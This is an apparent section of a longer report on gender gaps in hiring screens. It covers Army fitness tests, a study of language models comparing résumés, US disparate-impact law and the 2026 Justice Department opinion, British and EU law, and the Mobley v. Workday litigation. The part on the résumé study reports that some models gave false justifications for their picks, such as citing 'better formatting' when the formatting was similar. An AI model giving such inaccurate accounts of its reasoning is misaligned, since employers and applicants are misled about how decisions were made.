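Criterion evidence is only as good as the criterion, and for most office jobs the most convenient criterion is a manager's rating. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), which the Third Circuit summarises in its first *Lanning* opinion, a paper mill preparing for trial hired a psychologist, who found that its tests correlated with supervisors' ratings. The Supreme Court found the study inadequate for several reasons, including that it had concentrated on employees in jobs near the top, whose good scores were little evidence of what a new worker in a junior job needed.

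Ratings can also be biased, and a biased screen may then look more valid than a fair one. Suppose men and women do equally good work, but managers rate every woman one standard deviation below a man whose work is just as good. Their ratings are otherwise accurate. A fair screen measures the quality of applicants' work with some random error, as large as the real differences between people. A biased screen does the same and then takes one standard deviation off every woman's score. With equal numbers of men and women, the results are:

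| Screen | Correlation with managers' ratings | Correlation with actual work | Women who pass if 30% of men do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.63 | 0.71 | 30% |
| Biased | 0.75 | 0.67 | 11% |

The biased screen predicts real performance less well but matches the ratings more closely, because it repeats the managers' mistake. An employer who compared the two screens only against the ratings would choose the biased one, and could present its higher correlation as proof of validity. A model trained on the ratings would tend to repeat the same mistake.

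Past hiring decisions have this flaw too, and nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have performed. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* criticises earlier tests of language models on both grounds, because those tests scored a model by its agreement with human raters or past hires. Sales figures and error counts are harder for a manager to distort, though a manager who decides which employees get the best customers can still skew the sales figures.

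### One standard or two

The Army responded to the 2022 findings by dropping the single standard. It reduced some of the standards for women and older soldiers, according to The Hill's *Army approves reduced physical fitness standards for women, older soldiers*. By 2024, 98% of active-duty men and 95% of active-duty women were passing, according to *The Army's Fitness Standards May Shift in 2025* (2024). The impact ratio had risen from about 0.57 among enlisted soldiers to 0.97, largely because a woman could now pass with a performance that would fail a man of the same age.

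Whether separate fitness standards for men and women are fair depends on what the test is for. They are defensible if the Army wants to know whether soldiers keep themselves fit, since the same running time can reflect more training in a woman than in a man. They are not defensible for testing who can carry a wounded soldier, because the weight is the same for men and women.

Since June 2025 the Army has tried to separate these purposes. The U.S. Army's *Army Fitness Test* describes a replacement test that holds men and women in 21 combat specialties to the same standard. They need at least 350 points in total and at least 60 on each event. Soldiers in other jobs need 300 points, on scales that vary with sex and age. The change partly answers RAND's objection, because the Army now demands more only in jobs it expects to be harder.

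Other parts of the new test are harder to justify. The Army dropped the standing power throw because it was technical and risked injury, although in the 2022 review no event was more closely related to women's times on the combat simulation. The combat standard is also still lower for older soldiers. If close combat requires a certain level of fitness, an older infantryman needs it as much as a young woman does. The Army explains that older soldiers often serve in less demanding roles, yet it holds everyone in a combat specialty to the combat standard regardless of assignment. It is therefore hard to call the 350 points a minimum in the sense of *Lanning*. The Army will probably not have to defend them as one, because federal courts have generally not applied the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act to uniformed troops.

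The Defense Department has extended sex-neutral standards to combat roles in all the services. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the change in September 2025, and Sampson (2026), in *Pentagon codifies fitness standards across branches*, reports that regulations followed on August 31, 2026. The Marine Corps had begun in January, requiring every Marine in a combat specialty to score 210 of 300 points on a test consisting of a run, a plank and either push-ups or pull-ups. Kehrt (2026), in *Hegseth Made the Fitness Test Harder for Women in Combat Roles*, found that more than 90% of the 400 women in those specialties who had taken the test passed. These women already had to meet the same job-specific standards as men.

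That result can't be compared directly with the Army's 52%, because the tests differ. The two pools of women also differ, because women who choose the infantry and train for it are not a random sample of women, or even of women soldiers. An employer therefore can't defend a gap by pointing out that men are stronger or more experienced on average, since the relevant difference is the one among the people who applied.

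The justices in *Dothard* disagreed over how to show that a job requirement excludes more women than men. Justice White doubted that women who wanted to guard Alabama's prisons resembled women in general, and he wanted figures on actual applicants. The majority answered that those figures might be misleading too, because a woman who weighs 110 pounds won't bother to apply for a job that requires 120. Both objections are sound. An employer defending its own screen at least has the applications and can check how much of the gap the requirement explains. If a licence requirement explains 6 points of a 9-point gap, for example, the other 3 need another explanation.

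### Whether another screen would do as well

A less discriminatory alternative may be a more direct measure of the same ability, as the Court suggested in *Dothard*. It may also be a lower cutoff, or the same test with one part left out. The Army's figures give an example of the last kind. In its second study, all eight events explained 83.5% of the variation in simulation times, and four of them, not including the leg tuck, explained 83.2%. The Army could have dropped the leg tuck, in which women did much worse than men, and predicted simulation times almost as well.

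Training is another possible alternative. Many of SEPTA's serving officers failed its fitness test at first, but by 1996, after SEPTA had begun rewarding progress, 86% met its standards. If applicants could improve as much at the police academy, the employer could test them at the end of training. That would cost more, since some recruits would fail after months on the payroll. The court upheld SEPTA's right to test before training.

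Hardly any alternative would serve the employer "as well" as the existing screen if it had to match that screen exactly in accuracy and cost. If a slightly worse screen can count, someone has to decide how much accuracy a smaller gap is worth. Evidence that people can do the job without passing the test helps, but it may not be enough. SHRM describes a woman who had been a firefighter in Janesville, Wisconsin, since 2007 and failed the seven-event physical test in nearby Madison in 2014. She sued, and the Seventh Circuit ruled for Madison.

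Looking for alternatives is much easier with software. A police force that wants to compare two running tests needs people to take them. An employer that screens with a language model can rerun last year's applications with a different prompt, or with the dates of employment removed, and measure how the gap changes. It is harder to tell how the quality of the shortlist changes, because that requires a sound measure of quality.

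### Requirements on a résumé

Few office jobs have a requirement as definite as lifting a certain weight. For most, a résumé gives indirect evidence of whether someone can do the job, and some of that evidence differs between men and women for reasons that may have little to do with the work.

A career break is a typical case. An employer might worry that an applicant who has been away for three years has lost skills, which is plausible in a field that changes quickly. But time away is an imperfect proxy for skill, much as height was for strength in *Dothard*, because people can keep up with their field during a break or fall behind while employed. A short test of current skills or a recently renewed professional certificate would be more direct evidence. An employer who worries that a mother will leave again is predicting her behaviour from a stereotype rather than assessing her skill.

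Experience is easier to justify as a requirement, because people learn on the job. The difficulty, as with SEPTA's run, is deciding how much the job needs. Suppose new engineers take about three years to work without supervision and improve little after eight. The employer could easily defend a three-year minimum, but would find it harder to defend ranking an applicant with twelve years above one with eight. That ranking will tend to favour men if more of the women have taken time out of work. The employer can check whether its own engineers with twelve years' experience do better work than those with eight.

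Relying on self-described skills can make men and women appear to differ in a required skill when they don't. If men write that they "led" a project and women in the same role write that they "helped deliver" it, the screen will record a difference in leadership that exists only in the wording. Giving every applicant the same short task, or asking them all how large a team and budget they were responsible for, would reduce this effect.

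Long hours may be a real requirement, as when a hospital needs doctors at night. In other workplaces they are a custom, and the employer could divide the work differently. Even where the need is real, most résumés don't state when the applicant can work, so a screener that tries to judge availability has to guess from signs of family life. The employer could instead tell all applicants the hours and ask whether they can work them.

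A language model complicates all four cases because the employer may never have chosen the requirement. Someone has to enter the words that a keyword filter looks for, but a model given only a job title and a résumé may mark down career breaks without anyone having asked it to. The employer must then work out what the model is responding to before it can argue that the job requires it.

### Whether models pick the better-qualified candidate

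Testing whether a screener responds to qualifications requires pairs of candidates where the right choice is known. Castleman, Shen and colleagues constructed such pairs for *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (February 2026). They collected 186 job postings in 25 categories and used language models to sort each posting's contents into required and preferred qualifications. For each job, they generated a basic résumé with exactly the required qualifications. They made worse candidates by removing one to three of these qualifications, and better candidates by adding one to three of the preferred ones. For equally qualified pairs, they copied the basic résumé, reworded it, and gave the copies names, awards or memberships that suggested a different race or gender.

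Nine models then compared the candidates two at a time and could pick one or abstain. When one candidate was better, only picking that candidate counted as correct. When the two were equal, the right response was to abstain. The ranges below show results for résumés written by two different models, and the last two columns show how often each screener picked the man, the woman or neither from equally qualified pairs:

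| Model | Correct, one qualification apart | Correct, three apart | Equal nurse practitioners: man / woman / neither | Equal wind turbine technicians: man / woman / neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 1 / 2 / 97% | 7 / 4 / 89% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 9 / 9 / 82% | 17 / 17 / 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 1 / 1 / 98% | 0 / 0 / 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 23 / 24 / 53% | 26 / 35 / 40% |
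| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 17 / 31 / 53% | 29 / 38 / 33% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 3 / 3 / 94% | 4 / 8 / 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 36 / 35 / 28% | 28 / 46 / 26% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 28 / 33 / 39% | 33 / 49 / 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 0 / 1 / 99% | 0 / 1 / 99% |

Most models did well when candidates were three qualifications apart and much worse when they were one apart. The smaller gap is probably more common near the cutoff in a competitive pool. The median model made 93% of its errors by abstaining and 7% by choosing the worse candidate. Abstaining does little harm if a recruiter then reads both résumés, but it could do a lot if the tool treats an abstention as a rejection. Models were also somewhat less accurate when candidates differed in soft skills, such as "curiosity" (81%), than when they differed in educational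 credentials (85%).

When the two candidates were equally qualified, the models that did not abstain tended to favor women. They picked women more often in 11 of the table's 18 combinations of model and job, men more often in 2, and both equally often in 5. The study also reports figures for software engineers, but these are identical for gender and race in every model, which looks like a copying error.

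When the researchers made the models choose, the models again picked women more often overall, though GPT-5 showed negligible differences. Allowing models to abstain reduces the number of arbitrary choices, but the remaining choices can still favor one gender. GPT-4o mini abstained on 18% of the technician pairs and picked the woman in about 60% of the rest. Llama 3.3 70B treated men and women almost identically by abstaining when candidates were equally qualified, but it also failed to pick the better candidate about half the time when they differed by one qualification.

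All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. The larger and newer ones generally chose the better candidate more often, so current models would probably score higher. Even a perfect score would support only part of the four-premise defence. Castleman and colleagues took the qualifications from job postings, which may list qualifications the job doesn't need. Their better candidates also had all the qualifications of the worse ones and more, which is seldom true of real applicants. One applicant may have a master's degree and a two-year break while another has four more years of experience, and the posting doesn't make clear which matters more. The conditional gap depends heavily on how a model weighs such differences, and the study's method can't determine which weighting is right.

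An employer who wanted to show that a model's gap was job-related would therefore have to do much the same work as the Army. It would have to establish what the job requires, show that the model's scores follow those requirements, and check the scores against later performance, separately for men and women, using a measure of performance that doesn't repeat old biases. It would also have to look for another version with a smaller gap. The results would hold only for the setup it tested. When a person reworded the prompt, for example, Gemma 3 12B's share of correct choices for software engineers fell from 96% to 69%.

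Models' explanations of their choices are poor evidence because some were false. Models sometimes described two candidates as equally qualified, then justified choosing one by its "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. Vendors have also published little evidence. Castleman and colleagues cite an earlier review of 18 companies selling hiring assessments, only one of which had published validation studies of its models.

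### Why a paired gap has no such defence

The job-requirement defence fails on several of its premises when the gap comes from paired résumés. The two résumés list the same qualifications, so they show the screener no difference in any required qualification. The name is not a skill, and screening without it would measure every qualification just as well.

If something that résumés leave out matters for the job, the employer can ask about it or test for it instead of inferring it from an applicant's name. Suppose that among applicants with identical résumés, the men turn out slightly better on average because of some missing factor. A model that gave men a small bonus would then predict performance a little better, but it would also mark down every woman for a weakness that many of them don't have. Alabama's argument for its height requirement had the same flaw, since the state could have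 tested strength directly. In *Dothard* the U.S. Supreme Court noted that federal courts agreed that an employer may not refuse to hire an individual man or woman on the basis of stereotypes about their sex.

US law allows sex itself to be a job qualification in extremely narrow circumstances, as in *Dothard*. The Court struck down the height and weight minimums but let Alabama keep women out of guard jobs involving close contact with inmates in its maximum-security men's prisons. The prisons were so violent and understaffed, with sex offenders scattered through open dormitories, that the Court thought a woman's presence could itself endanger security. Justice Marshall objected that the state was using its own unconstitutional prison conditions to justify excluding women.

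Even that exception can't justify a typical paired gap. An employer who relies on it has to claim that the job requires a man. Passing 50% of résumés under men's names and 48% under women's contradicts that claim, since nearly as many women pass. A screener should pass no women if the job requires a man, and otherwise the name should make no difference, so a 2-point gap is unjustified either way. The same is true of a 2-point gap in favour of women, which Castleman and colleagues' evidence suggests is at least as likely with some models.

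An investigator must make sure that the paired résumés differ only in the applicant's apparent sex. If one mentions an award from a women's engineering society and the other mentions no award, a difference in pass rates may reflect the award. If many properly matched pairs show a stable average gap, the employer can argue that the gap is too small to be worth removing, but not that the job requires it.

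## What the law accepts from employers and from automated tools

No US statute sets a maximum gender gap in employers' pass rates. Under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, whether a gap is lawful depends mostly on its cause, so a large gap can be lawful and a small one unlawful.

### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for some of its jobs. Both requirements kept out black applicants and employees at higher rates than white ones. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Court objected that neither requirement was significantly related to job performance.

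*Griggs* did not fully settle who had to prove what. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), most of the cannery workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery were nonwhite, and most people in the other jobs were white. The Supreme Court refused to infer discrimination from that imbalance alone and required the workers to identify the specific practice that caused it. The employer then had only to produce some evidence of a business reason, and the workers had to prove that the reason was inadequate. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress again required employers to prove their justification, but it kept the requirement that workers identify a specific practice.

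The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that argues for narrowing the law, sets out the three steps that have applied since 1991:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by sex, race or another protected trait.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
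3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

If an employer's licence requirement leads it to pass 30% of men and 24% of women, a rejected woman would point to the requirement and the 6-point gap. The employer would show that nobody can legally do the work without a licence. She could reply that new recruits could get the licence in their first month, and she would win if that worked equally well.

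The size of the gap matters mainly at the first step, where courts use the significance tests and, less consistently, the four-fifths rule. The 1991 Act sets no figure for any of the three steps.

One clause of the 1991 Act could matter a great deal for language models, because without it the most opaque screeners would be the hardest to challenge. If an applicant shows that the parts of a selection process can't be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. A model that reads a résumé and returns a single score could well qualify, because even the employer may be unable to say how much a career break affected the score.

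### The federal government drops the theory

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to stop prioritizing disparate-impact enforcement. According to the order, as quoted by the Justice Department, disparate-impact liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups' outcomes differ. The Justice Department and the EEOC then stopped using the theory in their civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges that relied on disparate impact, though the people who had filed them could still sue at their own expense.

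In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the way her agency had been applying Title VII's disparate-impact provisions was constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, answered on June 9 that it was not. The office singled out the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule.

Other agencies acted on the opinion within weeks. The Office of Personnel Management, which writes the hiring rules for federal agencies, removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations, effective July 31. NT Lakis, an employment law firm, notes that federal agencies must still select people by job-related methods, and that the EEOC's own version of the Guidelines remained valid for private employers. ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) reports that in the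 same month the administration moved to scrap the yearly workforce reports that tens of thousands of private employers have had to file for 60 years.

By October 2026 the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind the Guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* that the commission also voted that month to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records. Sending a proposal for review has no legal effect on employers, and the four-fifths rule stays in the EEOC's regulations until the commission issues a final rule removing it.

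### Three corrections to the test

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the statute is constitutional only if courts read it narrowly. It proposes a correction at each of the three steps rather than asking for the statute to be struck down.

The largest correction is to the employer's defence. The employer would have to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements would count as job-related unless the applicant proved otherwise. Applicants would have to show, from their first court filing onwards, that the practice itself produced the gap, rather than some outside factor. An alternative practice would have to serve the employer just as well, including on cost, and the employer would win if the alternative's cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable.

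On this reading, disparate impact is a way to detect hidden intent. An employer probably wants to exclude women if it keeps an arbitrary requirement when a substitute would work as well, cost nothing and exclude fewer of them. That inference fails if the requirement has some sensible purpose, and the case then fails too.

Very large gaps would then be easy to defend. SEPTA would hardly have needed years of litigation to defend its timed run for transit police, which few women passed, because running has an obvious link to police work. An employer whose language model had a 10-point gap could say that the model's scores reflect suitability for the job. A rejected woman would then have to show that this claim was implausible, or find another screen that cost no more and was beyond reasonable dispute as good.

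Some of the three corrections are better founded than others. The one on causation largely restates a part of *Wards Cove* that Congress did not change. The Office of Legal Counsel also quotes *Wards Cove* for its standard on alternatives, but the 1991 Act requires courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before that decision. The standard still has some earlier support, because four justices said in 1988 that courts should consider an alternative's cost.

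The correction that would help employers most, a list of presumptively job-related practices, is also the weakest. The list includes a high-school graduation requirement, which is one of the two requirements the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, which had rigidly segregated its jobs by race and introduced a test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That risk may well be why the company lost, but the Court ruled against it even though it accepted the finding that the company had no discriminatory intent.

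The wording of the statute is another obstacle. "Business necessity" would not normally describe something merely convenient, though the Office of Legal Counsel can cite an 1819 case in which the Supreme Court read "necessary" to mean useful. The Office takes much of the rest of its standard from *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, but the Court was not interpreting the phrase "business necessity" there because the housing statute has no such clause.

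### Whether liability for impact leads to quotas

The constitutional case for these corrections depends on the claim that the Guidelines pressure employers to choose people by race or sex. Nearly every hiring practice produces a gap for some group, and proving a practice valid is expensive. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 items that the Guidelines treat as essential for documenting criterion evidence, 19 for content evidence and 25 for construct evidence. An employer could avoid all that by selecting people by race or sex so that the groups' rates match. The government may not order employers to do this, and the argument holds that it therefore may not pressure them to do it either.

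The leading example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), finding that it had no strong basis for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. The Office of Legal Counsel takes this as proof that the threat of disparate-impact liability pushes employers to discriminate, since the city did so to avoid a liability it probably didn't face.

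Burrows, who chaired the EEOC before Lucas, calls the quota claim incorrect and says it was made without evidence. In her view, the law can't force employers to favour some groups, because it protects every group and forbids only unjustified impact. She also rejects the opinion's reliance on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court required a strong inference of intentional discrimination before a voting map could violate the Voting Rights Act. That case concerned a district a state had deliberately drawn by race, while Title VII's rules on hiring are race-neutral.

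The Office of Legal Counsel agrees that disparate-impact law protects men and white applicants too, and it cites a section of Title VII under which no employer has to give preferences to correct a statistical imbalance. An employer who hired by quota would therefore violate Title VII. The remaining dispute is over whether fear of a lawsuit influences employers more than the text of the law does. It plausibly influences some, because an employer can lose a lot of money in a case it would eventually win. But the office's opinion supports the claim with the New Haven example, warnings from judges and legal scholarship, and gives no figures on how often employers respond to a gap with a quota instead of a better test.

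The opinion's argument is also mostly about race and covers sex only briefly. Courts apply their strictest constitutional test when the government classifies people by race and a somewhat less demanding one when it does so by sex. A court could therefore accept that liability for racial gaps needs narrowing and still see less of a constitutional problem with an ordinary case about a gender gap. But the same words of the statute cover both, so a court that read them narrowly for race would probably do the same for sex.

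### What an employer still risks

The opinion doesn't bind courts. Lawyers and economists told Bloomberg Government that it can't protect employers from private lawsuits or state agencies, and that employers should keep checking their hiring for disparities. *Griggs* is still good law, and only Congress can repeal the 1991 text. Legal scholars quoted by Bloomberg Government expect the opinion to lay the groundwork for asking the Supreme Court to reconsider *Griggs*.

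Stefanie Camfield, a lawyer who advises employers, pointed out that many decisions made now are unlikely to reach litigation before Trump's term ends. A firm that in 2026 adopts a screen with a large gap might therefore have to defend it under an administration that has gone back to the old policy.

The federal retreat has probably affected whether gaps are discovered more than whether they are legal. An unlawful gap can last for years if nobody with access to the hiring records looks for it, and a rejected applicant doesn't know what share of men or women passed. EEOC investigators can ask an employer for those figures, but they no longer do so in disparate-impact cases. Labor economists told Bloomberg Government that fewer new clients had been asking for company-wide audits in recent years.

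An employer who knowingly marks down women's names commits disparate treatment, whatever the government's position on disparate impact, and the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that statistics can help prove intent. Disparate treatment is much harder to establish when a language model marks down women's names without anyone having planned or noticed it, because US courts usually look for a discriminatory motive and no person has one. A woman rejected by such a model may have to rely on disparate impact, the theory that federal agencies have abandoned.

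### Indirect discrimination in Europe and Britain

EU and British law call disparate impact indirect discrimination, and neither sets a ratio. Under the EU's 2006 directive on equal treatment of men and women at work, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice would put one sex at "a particular disadvantage". The employer can justify the practice by a legitimate aim if the means are appropriate and necessary. Britain's Equality Act 2010 has nearly the same test, with the practice justified if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

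Courts have found a disadvantage at ratios that would easily satisfy the four-fifths rule. In the 1990s, London Underground introduced a shift pattern that Susan Edwards, a train driver and single mother, couldn't work. All 2,023 male drivers could work it, and so could 20 of the 21 women, which gives a ratio of women's to men's rates of 0.95. The Court of Appeal still upheld her claim in 1998. It allowed the tribunal to consider how few women drivers there were, and the common knowledge that more women than men care for children alone.

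In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), two women challenged a British rule that protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition, a ratio of 0.89. The European Court of Justice doubted that this difference alone was large enough to suggest sex discrimination, but said that a smaller gap could be enough if it was persistent and relatively constant. A majority of the House of Lords later found that the gap had lasted long enough, but held that the government had justified the rule. The case arose under older wording that asked whether a "considerably smaller" proportion of women could comply, and the present wording is, if anything, easier for claimants.

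A model that consistently passes 48% of women and 50% of men produces a persistent and constant disparity of the kind the Luxembourg court described. That gap is much smaller than any in these cases, though, and no court has settled whether so small a difference would count as a particular disadvantage.

British claimants also don't have to explain why a practice disadvantages them. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), black and minority ethnic civil servants passed a promotion test at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the difference in results was enough to require a justification. An applicant screened by an opaque model could therefore rely on its pass rates without knowing how it made its decisions.

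British law is stricter than US law about unintended differences in treatment. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of pension age swim free, which at the time meant women from 60 and men from 65. A man of 61 had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords held that this was direct discrimination regardless of the council's motive, because he would have swum free if he had been a woman. The same reasoning would apply to a résumé-screening model that rejects an application under a woman's name but passes it under a man's. Employers generally can't justify direct sex discrimination by showing that the difference is small.

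### Whether the vendor counts as the employer

*Mobley v. Workday* is the first big test of US law on hiring software. Derek Mobley, a black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs, starting in 2017, at companies that used Workday's platform. He alleges that all of them turned him down, in one case less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday, not the employers. Workday replied that discrimination law covers employers and that it only sells software.

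In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (Lin, 2024), Judge Rita Lin let the disparate-impact claims against Workday go ahead because Title VII defines "employer" to include an employer's agents. A company becomes an agent if employers hand over to it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. By contrast, she wrote, the maker of a spreadsheet program isn't an agent when an employer uses the program to filter out all applicants over forty, because the program has no part in deciding whom to hire.

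Lin found nothing in federal discrimination law that distinguishes an automated agent from a human one. She thought such a distinction could "gut" the law by letting employers delegate discriminatory decisions to software. Under this reasoning, Title VII applies the same standard to a gap produced by a model as to one produced by a recruiter. She was ruling on whether Mobley's allegations, if true, would support a claim, and no court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

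The claims of intentional discrimination failed because Mobley had not alleged that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate. At the hearing, Lin had asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly programs its tool to reject graduates of historically black colleges. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about this before anyone could sue the employer for intentional discrimination. If the tool uses a language model, both the employer and the vendor may be unaware that it discriminates.

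In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to invite other applicants over forty to join his age claim, because he had alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's recommendation system to score and screen people. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this preliminary step as low. Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the relevant period, according to the blog Labor and Employment Law Insights. More than 15,000 people have joined the claim.

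Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Mobley asked in November 2025 to add three plaintiffs and claims of sex discrimination under Title VII and California law. On June 22, 2026, the judge let the California claims proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She held that Workday could be liable under state law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly declined to address that law in its June 2026 opinion, so the opinion does not affect the age claims.

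The plaintiffs have had trouble getting the data they need. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data secret, because its lawyers had selected the data and the tests were for legal advice. The judge found that Workday had not waived legal privilege by publicly mentioning that it tests for bias, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. She also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no right to obtain that data on demand. Workday did have to produce reports on the make-up of its own workforce, including the yearly reports that the EEOC is trying to abolish, because it uses the same tools in its own hiring.

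On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse to allow nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that each employer switches on and configures the tools, that recruiters make the decisions, and that no evidence shows the software scored most of the people who joined the age group. It also says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

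This last comparison is weaker than it looks, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly report rejections, with or without the software. To find out whether the tools made a difference, someone would need the customers' data to compare pass rates among all applicants. The argument about configuration is stronger, since the same software with different settings can produce different gaps. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

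### Extra rules for automated tools

Several governments have added rules for hiring software to their general discrimination law:

| Rule | Date it applies | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 5, 2023 | Yearly independent audit, published impact ratios, notice to applicants |
| California, civil rights regulations | October 1, 2025 | Four years of records; bias testing counts as evidence |
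| New Jersey, disparate-impact rules | December 15, 2025 | Spells out how state disparate-impact law covers automated tools |
| Illinois, amended Human Rights Act | January 1, 2026 | Bans AI use with a discriminatory effect; notice to applicants |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | October 1, 2026 | Bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims |
| California, privacy regulations | January 1, 2027 | Notice, a right to information and, with exceptions, a right to opt out |
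| Colorado, 2026 law replacing its 2024 AI Act | January 1, 2027 | Notice, explanations of adverse decisions, human review |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | First set for August 2, 2026; the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2, 2027 | Risk management, checks on data, records, human oversight |

None of these rules names a largest permitted gap.

New York City's law comes closest to setting a limit, because it requires employers to publish the impact ratios to which a limit would apply. An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The employer posts a summary on its website and tells applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.60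 complies as fully as one with a ratio of 1.00. Publishing the ratios may still attract lawsuits, and it gives rejected applicants evidence that they would otherwise struggle to get.

The published figure can be misleading. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the shares of men and women who score above the sample median, whatever cutoff the employer uses. If equal numbers of men and women apply and women's scores average 0.3 standard deviations below men's, as in the earlier table of cutoffs, about 56% of the men and 44% of the women score above the median, and the published ratio is 0.79. But if the employer's cutoff passes only 10% of men, the real ratio is 0.57. The audit also measures only the raw gap, so it doesn't show whether the gap comes from a licence requirement or from a penalty on women's names.

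Many employers can avoid the law. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and the city's rules define that narrowly, for example, as when the tool's output outweighs every other criterion. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can conclude that it needs no audit. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation for each day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but enforcement has been light. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

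California's civil rights regulations encourage employers to test their tools for bias but do not require it. A court may consider whether an employer tested, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results, so an employer who never tested has less to offer in its defence. The privilege ruling in *Mobley* creates a conflicting incentive, to have lawyers run the tests so that nobody else sees the results. A company will generally have to choose between using its results and keeping them confidential, because a court is unlikely to let it use favourable results as a defence while withholding the data behind them.

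Illinois and New Jersey mainly confirm that existing principles cover software. Illinois forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, and separately forbids them to use ZIP codes as a stand-in for protected traits. New Jersey's rules keep the familiar sequence of impact, justification and alternative. These rules matter more now that federal agencies have stopped enforcing disparate impact, since a state agency can still investigate. Mills calls Connecticut's ban on using AI as a defence the strictest employer-liability provision in any state. The ban may change little in practice, because the *Mobley* ruling already rejects the idea that employers escape liability by handing decisions to software.

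Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further by requiring developers and employers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, with yearly impact assessments. The legislature postponed the law and then, in 2026, replaced it before it took effect with a narrower one that mostly requires telling people about automated decisions and letting them ask for human review. Neither law set a numerical limit.

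The EU AI Act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The developer must manage risks, examine the training data for possible biases, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. An employer must assign trained people to that oversight, keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Employers have none of these duties when a recruiter reads the applications unaided, so a small gap is more likely to be detected if a model produced it. But the Act does not change the gap that the 2006 directive permits, because the biases developers must look for are those that could lead to discrimination EU law already prohibits.

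## What gaps human recruiters and language models produce

Since the 1980s, researchers have measured how employers respond to men's and women's names. In recent US experiments the average gap is close to zero, but gaps differ a lot between employers and kinds of job. Most language models released since 2024 slightly favour women, though the size and direction of a model's gap can change with the test.

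### Fictitious applicants, real employers

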